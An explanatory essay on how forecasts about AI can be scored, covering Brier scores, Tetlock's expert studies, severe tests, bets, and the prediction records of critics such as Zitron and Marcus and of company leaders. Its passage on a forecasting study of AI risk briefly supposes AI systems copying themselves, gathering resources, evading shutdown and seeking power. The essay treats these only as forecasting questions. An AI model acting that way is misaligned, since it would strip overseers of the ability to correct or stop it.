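A forecast needs a deadline, because without one, someone who predicts that a bubble will burst can always say that it hasn't burst yet. Deadlines can seem unfair when a forecast is early. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this as a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A critic who is unsure of the timing can give several dates, with a probability of perhaps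 0.1 for a crash by the end of 2027, 0.3 by 2029 and 0.6 by 2032.

The probabilities have to be numbers. In *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how American intelligence analysts wrote in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on the forecast, and nobody could have worked out how wrong they were, whatever happened. "AI could transform the economy" and "the bubble may well burst" have the same defect.

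A critic who writes all the questions can pick easy ones, so each side should contribute some. Both sides should look for questions on which their probabilities differ.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the usual way of scoring probabilities in 1950. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For N questions, the Brier score is

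B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where Σ means adding up the squared gaps for all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

Suppose there are ten questions about AI, and three of the events happen. A forecaster who gives 0.3 to all ten scores

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

A sceptic who thinks that nothing ever happens gives 0 to all ten and scores 3/10, or 0.30. A third person gives 0.8 to the three events that happen and 0.1 to the other seven, and scores

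(3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.019

Exaggerating doesn't help. If a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A critic who believes 0.3 but says 0 for effect should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. Put all the questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability into one group. In each group, n is the number of questions, p is the stated probability and o is the share of events that happened. Let ō be the share that happened among all N questions. Then

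B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) × Σ n(p − o)²
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(o − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here Σ means the sum over the groups. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, so a lower number is better. It is zero if events in every group happen as often as forecast, so that, for example, exactly 30% of the events given a forecast of 0.3 happen. Resolution measures how well the forecaster's groups separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is highest when half of the events happen.

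| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0 for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 for the three that happen, 0.1 for the rest | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 for three that don't happen, 0.1 for the rest | 0.268 | 0.039 | 0.21 | 0.439 |

The first two forecasters have zero resolution because they put every question in one group. Someone with a catch-all explanation of AI news is likely to do the same, since the explanation gives no reason to expect one event more than another.

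The forecaster in the last row picked three events that didn't happen, but still has some resolution because the two groups turned out differently. The score is bad because the reliability penalty is large.

Murphy's split has practical limits. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* points out that forecasters' answers often have to be rounded before they can be grouped, and that the estimates of the parts are biased. The bias matters most when there are few questions. In the ten-question example, which is far too small to judge a person by, someone who picked three questions at random and gave them 0.8 would have an average resolution of 0.023 without knowing anything.

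### Why "nothing ever happens" can score well

The sceptic who said 0 every time did badly because three in ten of the events happened. Many questions about AI are about much rarer events, such as a particular company going bankrupt this year or a particular job disappearing.

Suppose there are 100 such questions and five of the events happen. The sceptic now scores 0.05, which looks much better than the 0.21 in the earlier example, but the questions were easier. A better-informed forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to ten of the events, four of which happen, and 0.01 to the other 90, one of which happens. This forecaster scores 0.034, about a third lower than the sceptic. But most people would remember the six events the forecaster took seriously that didn't happen, while the sceptic seems to have been wrong only five times in a hundred.

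A score therefore means little until someone compares it with a baseline, the score that a simple rule would get on the same questions. One rule is to give every event its base rate, which a real forecaster has to take from past events. (Nobody could have known the base rate of 0.3 in the example of ten questions in advance.) Two other rules are to predict no change and to extend the current trend, and for a fast-moving technology these can differ enormously. One person might predict that a test score will stay at 20% while another extends its rise of 20 points a year, and neither needs to know how the technology works.

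Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. In a large 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters did no better than the no-change and trend rules. One reason, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The State of AI Report remarks that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That is a little harsh. If a promoter had given each of those 100 events a probability of 0.6, the promoter would have scored 0.35, seven times as bad as the sceptic's score, and the comparison would have helped anyone deciding whether to believe the promoter. But the sceptic's score isn't evidence of insight into AI, because someone who had never heard of AI could have got the same score by giving every event a probability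 of 0.

Lists of failed predictions need a baseline too. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), noted that The Economist's forecasts for 2011 had missed the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita replied there in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) that anyone can find examples of failure, and that a fair assessment compares success rates across methods. Jones's list of broken promises by technology executives doesn't include the promises that executives kept, or show how often other people's predictions about technology fail.

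### What Tetlock found

Tetlock began his work on experts after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he recalled that in the 1980s liberals were sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse embarrassed both sides, but each found ways to rationalize its predictions. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that they could not learn from any result.

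He recruited about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity. For about twenty years he asked them questions about their own fields and others. Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a question could ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes.

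Gardner and Tetlock count 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably includes a separate probability for each of a question's three outcomes, since 28,000 questions would then produce about 84,000 numbers.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts, but slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the main finding was serious overconfidence.

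The experts' politics and qualifications made little difference, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. The hedgehogs were readier to call things certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing would have. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much.

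Someone who explains every AI announcement by the profit motive is thinking like a hedgehog, and so is someone who explains the future of every industry with one rising curve. Tetlock's result is a reason to expect both to forecast worse than people who mix several ideas, but it is an average over two overlapping groups and doesn't show that any particular big idea is false. A person may be right that overpriced shares eventually fall and still be very bad at predicting when. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs along these lines in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), arguing that a few simple principles, which hold when other things are equal, are the best guide in policy debates.

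Tetlock also described how hard it is to hold experts to what they said. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book on the study, he lists what supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq said when nobody found the weapons they had predicted. Some said that searchers would still find the weapons, or that the weapons were in Syria. Others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been "the right mistake", or that Iraq would be better off in the long run. People could check the claim about Syria by searching there, but supporters could have made the claim about the right mistake whatever the searchers found.

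### Explaining a result afterwards

A critic who correctly predicts that an AI product will fail seems to deserve more credit than one who explains the failure a week later. Philosophers call the later explanation accommodation, and they disagree about why it should count for less when the product failed in the same way in both cases.

Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that someone who adjusts a theory until it fits every past result will fit the accidents in the data as well as the patterns, and the theory will then do badly on new results. Statisticians call this overfitting. For example, a critic looking back over a year of AI news might conclude that systems succeed when a computer can check the answers, except in biology and except when the company was about to raise money. Because each exception was added to cover one awkward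 case, there is little reason to expect the theory to fit the next year's news, even though it fits the past year's perfectly.

A critic who predicted results correctly can't have fitted the theory to them, because they hadn't happened yet. The critic may still have been lucky, but the odds of that are easy to calculate. Five yes-or-no results can come out in 32 different ways. If each result is as likely as its opposite, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of predicting all five. Someone who invents a theory afterwards can fit it to any of the 32.

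Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known results, is a bad method only if the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. A critic can guard against it by building a theory on half of last year's news and testing it on the other half. The second half is also in the past, but it still tests the theory because the critic didn't use it to build it. Einstein's theory of gravitation likewise explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists counted this as strong support because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match the orbit.

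The debate continues, and Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has its own benefit. Most people still object to someone pretending to have predicted what they only explained. *State of the field* observes that this looks like an attempt to claim more support for a theory than it has, which makes sense only if prediction provides more support. Commentators may do this unintentionally, since it is easy to believe after a surprise that one saw it coming, but a dated forecast prevents that.

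### Severe tests

A correct prediction is weak evidence for a claim if it would have come true anyway. Mayo, the philosopher of statistics who defended Popper, built her account of evidence on this point. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* quotes her 1996 definition, under which a claim has passed a severe test to the extent that it would probably have failed the test if it were false.

Suppose a sceptic says that an AI system can't complete a simulated attack, tests it once, and sees it fail. If the system really succeeds three times in ten, as Mythos did on "The Last Ones", the sceptic had a 70% chance of seeing a failure and keeping a false belief, so the test wasn't severe. Ten failures in a row would be much better evidence, because a system with that success rate would produce them only about 3% of the time.

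Companies can run weak tests as well. A system that works one time in twenty has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and the company can show a video of that attempt. To judge the test, a viewer needs to know how the other 49 went.

Very general theories are harder to test severely. Newton's theory of gravitation passed precise tests for two centuries, but nearly all of them would have come out the same if Einstein's theory were true instead, as it turned out to be. Similarly, "AI is overhyped" could pass many tests that a different broad view would also pass. Critics can devise severe tests more easily if they start with narrower claims, such as a claim about what one system will fail to do.

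### Opponents who agree on a test

Opponents can help each other find good tests. In an adversarial collaboration, each side shows that it can describe the other's view without caricature, and both agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about the answer. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were concerned researchers who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI.

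The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views. Together with the researchers, they suggested about 250 possible cruxes, which were questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change what they believed about 2100.

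A crux has to be informative and reasonably likely to go either way. The researchers give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 20%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. By the study's standards, this is a good crux for Alice.

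After all this, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Even that movement was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they were responding to the attention politicians and the public were giving to the danger.

Each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have kept them apart. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a broader set of disasters from AI a 30% chance over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought of what happened to other large animals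 when humans arrived.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Progress in writing code did even less to bring the two sides together. Both thought it likely that AI would reach the level described in the question, with medians of 65% and 70%. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% if it did and 16% if it didn't, while the median sceptic would say 0.12% in both cases. The sceptics didn't see writing code as a reason to worry, but they did name things that would worry them, including new technologies capable of killing everyone and AI systems that seek power. Their unchanged estimate on this one question therefore doesn't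 show that their view was immune to evidence.

The study couldn't establish who is right, and the answers due in 2030 may not either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

It is also unclear how well people can predict their own future opinions. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants treated this as one of the most alarming possibilities when they spent ten minutes on it, but when they spent an hour, the median participant said it would make catastrophe less likely, perhaps because the world would react in time. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly change their views, although political attention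 did change the views of several of them during the study.

The study had only eleven people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how a typical sceptic would behave. But other adversarial collaborations have also produced few conversions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% of the answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% called it complicated. Many thought they had learned where each theory works, which is useful even if nobody abandons their theory.

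The method has a built-in weakness. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, explains that every theory must make a prediction about the test. Such a test may concern something that isn't central to any of the theories. Opponents in the AI debate could likewise agree on a dozen questions that matter little to either side.

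*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI from guests on a popular podcast and concluded that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their beliefs about cause and effect and their predictions, and less in their moral views. Evidence can in principle settle that kind of disagreement, though it may take decades.

### What a bet adds

Forecasts are easy to make, and many people don't care much whether theirs are accurate. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the Cato exchange that people often make predictions to show which side they are on or how much authority they have. He recommended betting, because people who bet lose money when they are wrong.

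A bet also sets a limit on what probability a person should hold. Someone who risks £30 to win £70 if an event happens should believe that its chance is at least 30%, since 0.3 × £70 equals 0.7 × £30. The person on the other side should believe that it is at most 30%. But the bet doesn't show how far apart they are. Two people with estimates of 29% and 31% can make the same bet as two with estimates of 1% and 99%.

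Betting odds can also misrepresent what people believe, because money is worth more in some circumstances than in others. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that AI shares will crash next year. In a crash she would probably lose her job, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her. For a ticket that pays £1 if there is a crash, she would pay up to

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.33

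or 33p. An observer might conclude that she expects a crash with a probability of 33%, but she is partly buying insurance. Cochrane calls this kind of adjusted figure the risk-neutral probability.

Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction if it happened, so the doubter usually pays first. Suppose the doubter gives the believer £100 now, and the believer promises to repay £200 in ten years if people are still around. At 5% interest, £100 would grow to £163. The believer therefore gains on average only if the chance of survival is below 163/200, which means a chance of extinction above about 19%. The doubter also has to trust that the believer will still have £200.

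A person who can influence the result shouldn't bet on it. An Anthropic employee who bet that the company's list would reach 1,000 fixed flaws might be tempted to count generously. Refusing to bet is weak evidence of insincerity, because people may disapprove of gambling or have no money to spare. People who don't bet can still publish a probability and let others score it.

### Whether only trivial things can be scored

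One objection is that forecasters can score whether a list reaches 1,000 entries, but not whether AI is good for the world. Reviewers raised a similar objection with Tetlock, telling him that political judgment was too subjective to study, and he partly agreed. Whether Harry Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan depends on how soon Japan would have surrendered after a harmless demonstration, which nobody can observe, and on how one weighs different lives.

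Tetlock thought that good judges should also hold consistent beliefs and change them in response to evidence. This can be tested even for beliefs that are too broad to score for accuracy. If a critic says in March that a certain result would make them less confident that AI is a bubble, and the result arrives in April, anyone can ask whether the critic's confidence fell.

Declining to score forecasts also doesn't stop people from relying on them. As a statistician in the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the general knew this, but "needs them for planning purposes". A company deciding whether to replace its translators, or a government deciding whether to regulate AI, relies on some forecast even if nobody has written it down.

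A large claim can often be broken into smaller ones. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy presumably expects changes in productivity, the price of translation, and the number of junior programmers companies hire. No single figure would prove the claim, but someone whose predictions were wrong for all of them should doubt it.

How much we can learn from the small questions depends on the claim. Judging by the 5% from Rosenberg and colleagues, we may learn very little from these questions by 2030 about extinction by 2100, and on that subject the objection is largely right. But most charges of hype concern the much nearer future. If a critic says a product won't do what its advertisement promises, a question that anyone can score within a year may cover the whole dispute.

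## How critics, enthusiasts and forecasters have scored on AI

Enough public predictions about AI have now come due for people to grade them. Few included probabilities, so most graders couldn't calculate a Brier score and counted how many came true instead. That count means little unless readers know who chose the predictions, who graded them, and whether someone on the other side would have expected the same results.

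### Ed Zitron and the limits of AI

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter that attacks the AI industry. The newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked how well Zitron's predictions had held up.

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to come true. He judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" among the remaining predictions that had come due.

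Several predictions were real tests, because the two sides expected different outcomes. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue grew by 22% at Meta, 17% at Microsoft and 15% at Google's parent company, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had reached 750 million users by the deadline.

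His most damaging mistake was about the technology. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" (quoted in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, 2026). His financial case depended on that claim. AI companies were spending heavily in the hope of much better models, so if the models stopped improving, the money would run out. That reasoning was sound, but the models did improve, and The Argument estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level.

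A Reddit user who graded Zitron marked another of his predictions as a failure because OpenAI had not collapsed within 12 to 24 months. Luu graded it more fairly by checking the original post, in which Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI had raised the money, but Luu gave no credit for this prediction either, since any company that loses money has to do one or the other.

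Leaving out near-certain predictions makes a large difference to a forecaster's score. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and all ten fail. Their Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. If they add 90 predictions at 99.9% confidence and all of those come true, their score falls to 0.098, even though the bold predictions still failed. That is better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% to everything.

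Luu's review has weaknesses. He plainly despises Zitron's writing, he graded the predictions alone, and a chatbot may have picked the most quotable ones. He expects the post to contain several errors and has already corrected one, where he had mistaken a remark that was probably about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. But readers can check the company accounts without trusting him. They can also check an error that the journalist Timothy B. Lee found in a spreadsheet Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The spreadsheet counted ten days in March twice, treated two months as one and left out other days. Zitron had taken his low total as a sign of something suspicious at Anthropic, but the discrepancy disappeared once Lee corrected the dates.

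Zitron has replied only briefly to questions about his record. According to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a post on Nick Heer's blog, Vanity Fair asked him about wrong predictions he had made since 2024, and he said he had learned a lot in those two years. The post objects that Luu found wrong predictions as late as November 2025. In the same interview, Zitron said that without the "insane financialization", language models were probably a $30-billion-a-year industry. Despite the specific figure, a defender could attribute any revenue above $30 billion to financialization.

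In November 2026, as AI shares were falling, Zitron (2026) complained in *Premium* that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". His complaint is fair when the prediction is about share prices, because a crash that comes two years late still hurts the people who bought at the top. But it can't excuse the claim that models had stopped improving in 2024, because they improved in 2025 and no later event can change that.

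Zitron's readers sometimes defend him by changing the claim. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called simianwords quoted his 2024 statement that AI video would not "get truly fixed just by waiting a year". Another commenter replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a business that justified the spending. A third said that nobody can time a bubble, so Zitron's predictions matter less than his analysis. That defence is weaker because his analysis included the claim that the technology was near its limits.

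Zitron now gives fewer dates. Luu quotes him saying that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and reports that most of the predictions he found after November 2025 were unfalsifiable or not yet due. Giving fewer dates will improve Zitron's record but make it less informative.

### Gary Marcus's small claims and large ones

At the end of 2025, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year as correct. There was no AGI, language models still made things up, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were unreliable, and few AI companies apart from Nvidia made a profit.

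This is a good score, but about what anyone who chose the predictions carefully should expect. If "high confidence" means 90%, a well-calibrated forecaster should get 15.3 out of 17. The number an enthusiast would have got wrong matters more. Musk had expected AGI by then, so predicting that it wouldn't arrive distinguishes Marcus from Musk, but not from the many AI researchers who didn't expect it either. When Marcus repeated the prediction for 2026, he admitted that it would no longer surprise many people. His prediction about agents was bolder, because companies had been promoting 2025 as the year agents would start doing people's work.

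Marcus scored his own predictions, and some of them, such as "the economics look dubious", depend heavily on his judgment because no figure can settle them. He also said many people would agree that the returns from scaling were diminishing. That may have been true of opinion in December 2025, but it was a poor guide to the next year, when models went on to complete much longer tasks in METR's tests.

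In March 2026, David Goldblatt published a much larger audit, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He was most accurate on specific, technical claims, such as those about security flaws, and less accurate when he forecast a collapse.

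No person verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, Goldblatt explained that Claude had scored all 2,218 claims using its own judgment, without publishing a source for each verdict. As a cautious cross-check, ChatGPT had grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with what AI companies had published. One reader asked why an AI company's blog would ever confirm that the company was failing. Goldblatt conceded that having language models score claims about language models was circular, and said he had no clean answer except to invite people to check the data.

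The audit also scores each claim separately, a subtler problem that another commenter pointed out. Suppose Marcus writes that models still invent legal cases, that nobody can rely on them, and that the industry will therefore collapse. If the first two claims are true and the last is false, he scores two out of three, even though readers came for the prediction of collapse. A critic could raise the score further by adding more examples of invented cases.

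Marcus's technical claims are also mostly about the present. He may be right that a model can't do something on the day he writes, but we can infer little from that about next year's models. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argues that he has sometimes cited failures that newer models had already fixed. So a high score on such claims shows that Marcus is good at finding faults, which is useful to prospective buyers, but it isn't much evidence that he can forecast how long the faults will last.

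### Did the bubble burst?

A forecast of a crash could have scored better in November 2026 than in March. Marcus had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that this might finally be happening. Over six months, shares in Nvidia had fallen by 29%, in Oracle by 35% and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by 54%. He also admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped.

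He wondered whether investors would still want shares in Anthropic, which was due to go public that week. They did, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares rose on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). But the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, far below the $2 trillion once expected (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index ended that week down 10% (NPR, *The AI boom had a really bad week*, 2026). AI shares were falling again in early December and helped to wipe out the market's gain for the week (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

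Marcus made one call here that was specific, dated and right. In September 2025 he described the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble", and by mid-November 2026 Oracle's shares had lost about 61%. People who disagreed with him, such as the investors buying Oracle at the time, would not have expected that fall.

The general warning from 2023 is harder to score. A share that triples and then falls by 29% is still worth more than twice its original price, so someone who sold on the first warning could regret it even after the fall. Marcus had said at the end of 2025 that valuations "may go up before they fall", which is consistent with most movements in share prices. The cause of the November falls is also uncertain. Marcus had argued from the start that the companies would struggle to make a profit because none of them could keep a lead. But the falls came just after Nvidia's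 chief executive had resigned in a scandal and opponents of data centres had done well in the midterm elections. Marcus thinks these events exposed an existing weakness. He may be right, but bad news alone can also make a market fall.

He predicted politics more accurately than prices. At the end of 2025 he predicted that AI would become an issue in the midterms for the first time, and it did. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. That looks right for Oracle, but the record share sales of 2026 count against it.

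### Rodney Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. They cover self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and he plans to keep scoring them until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

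A "no earlier than" prediction stays correct for as long as nothing happens, so how much credit it deserves depends on what other people were predicting. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and carmakers had made milder promises with similar dates. Brooks deserves credit for predicting later dates for driverless cars than they did, but less for his prediction about the robot dog, since few people expected one by now.

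Brooks also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning, the method behind most of today's systems, would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He later counted this as correct because of language models such as ChatGPT. The timing was good, but language models are themselves a product of deep learning, so a stricter grader might not have counted it. Unlike most commentators, Brooks has kept the same list of predictions for years and left the misses on it, though he still grades it himself.

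### Bets between the two sides

When opponents bet, they at least have to agree in advance on what they are arguing about. In May 2022 Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029. He proposed five tasks, with Musk to win if AI managed any three:

- watch a film and say what is going on in it
- read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- cook competently in any kitchen
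- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk never took the bet, which would have been a real risk for him in 2022 and would now be a risk for Marcus. The Lean certificates in OpenAI's October release suggest much progress on the last task, although they were mostly for proofs the machine had just written, while the task covers any proof in the literature. Program length is no longer the obstacle in the coding task. Luu describes building a new search engine for text patterns, along with its own compiler, in minutes of human time, though he is an expert and doesn't say that it has no bugs. Films and novels look within reach, and the kitchen is probably furthest away. Nobody has ruled on any of the five, and judges would have much to argue about in words such as "any"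 and "bug-free".

At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepted a harder version. It keeps four of these tasks and adds six, and AI has to manage at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

The stakes show what each side had to believe. Let p be the probability that AI manages eight or more. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if

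p × $2,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which means that p has to be above 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus comes out ahead if p is anything below that. So Brundage was making a very strong claim and Marcus a very weak one, and a Marcus victory would fit a world in which he had thought AI would probably succeed. (People who bet for charity may also care more about the publicity than the odds.)

At the end of 2025, Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, and perhaps none. Three of the tasks require AI to produce, with little human help, books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar and discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. Brundage has a year left and needs AI to complete at least eight of the ten tasks, including at least one of these three. After OpenAI's work in mathematics, the discovery looks the most likely.

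Sceptics can also take the side of a bet that is harder to win. Freddie deBoer, who has called predictions of both utopia and extermination overheated, offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI will not meaningfully disrupt the economy by February 2029. He listed conditions and said he would lose if any of them failed. His bet is therefore a much stronger statement of his view than the Brundage bet is of Marcus's.

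Alexander had already won a bet about AI, though he first claimed victory too soon. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that within three years an AI system could draw detailed scenes that image generators then kept getting wrong, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The system had to get at least three of five scenes completely right, with ten attempts at each.

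Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. But the version he had access to did not generate people, so he had used robots instead. Vitor and many readers objected to the substitution and said he had judged some of the details too generously, and Alexander withdrew the claim. By the deadline in 2025, a newer OpenAI model had met the original terms.

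The first claim was wrong under the rules, but by 2025 Alexander's view of how fast the technology would move had proved right. Someone who had scored the argument in September 2022 by asking whether he was exaggerating would have marked him down. The terms had no rule for a system that refused to draw part of the scene, so both sides argued about robots.

Alexander also made Marcus the judge of one forecast, a good way to avoid that sort of argument. *Gary Marcus*, a page in an index of Alexander's blog, quotes Alexander's 97% probability that before 2030 somebody would release a deep-learning language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better than the best then available. Marcus's remark in October 2026 that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards AGI comes close to such an admission.

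### What the companies promised

Company leaders have missed many deadlines. They predicted a million robotaxis in 2020 and AGI in 2025, and neither arrived. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it was writing far less than that across the industry. The forecast looks more accurate for Anthropic's own programmers a year later, but that was after his deadline.

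AI companies have done much better on their forecasts for users and revenue. Google beat its Gemini target by 50%. Zitron found one of OpenAI's forecasts so outrageous that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime to say it aloud, but according to Luu, OpenAI has met it so far. In *Reality Check*, Zitron was just as angry about a report that OpenAI expected more than $125 billion in revenue in 2029, a forecast nobody can check yet.

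This difference makes sense because a company can see next year's orders and influence its sales, while no amount of effort guarantees a scientific breakthrough by a given month. Luu passes on Dennis Snell's point that Google could have reached almost any number of Gemini users by putting Gemini into everything it makes. A user count that a company can raise this way is weak evidence that people like the product, but reaching the target still counts against someone who said the company could not.

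### Futurists, annual reports and tournaments

Professional technology forecasters have a poor record. In 2022 Luu graded the old predictions of the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list, most of them about technology in general. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

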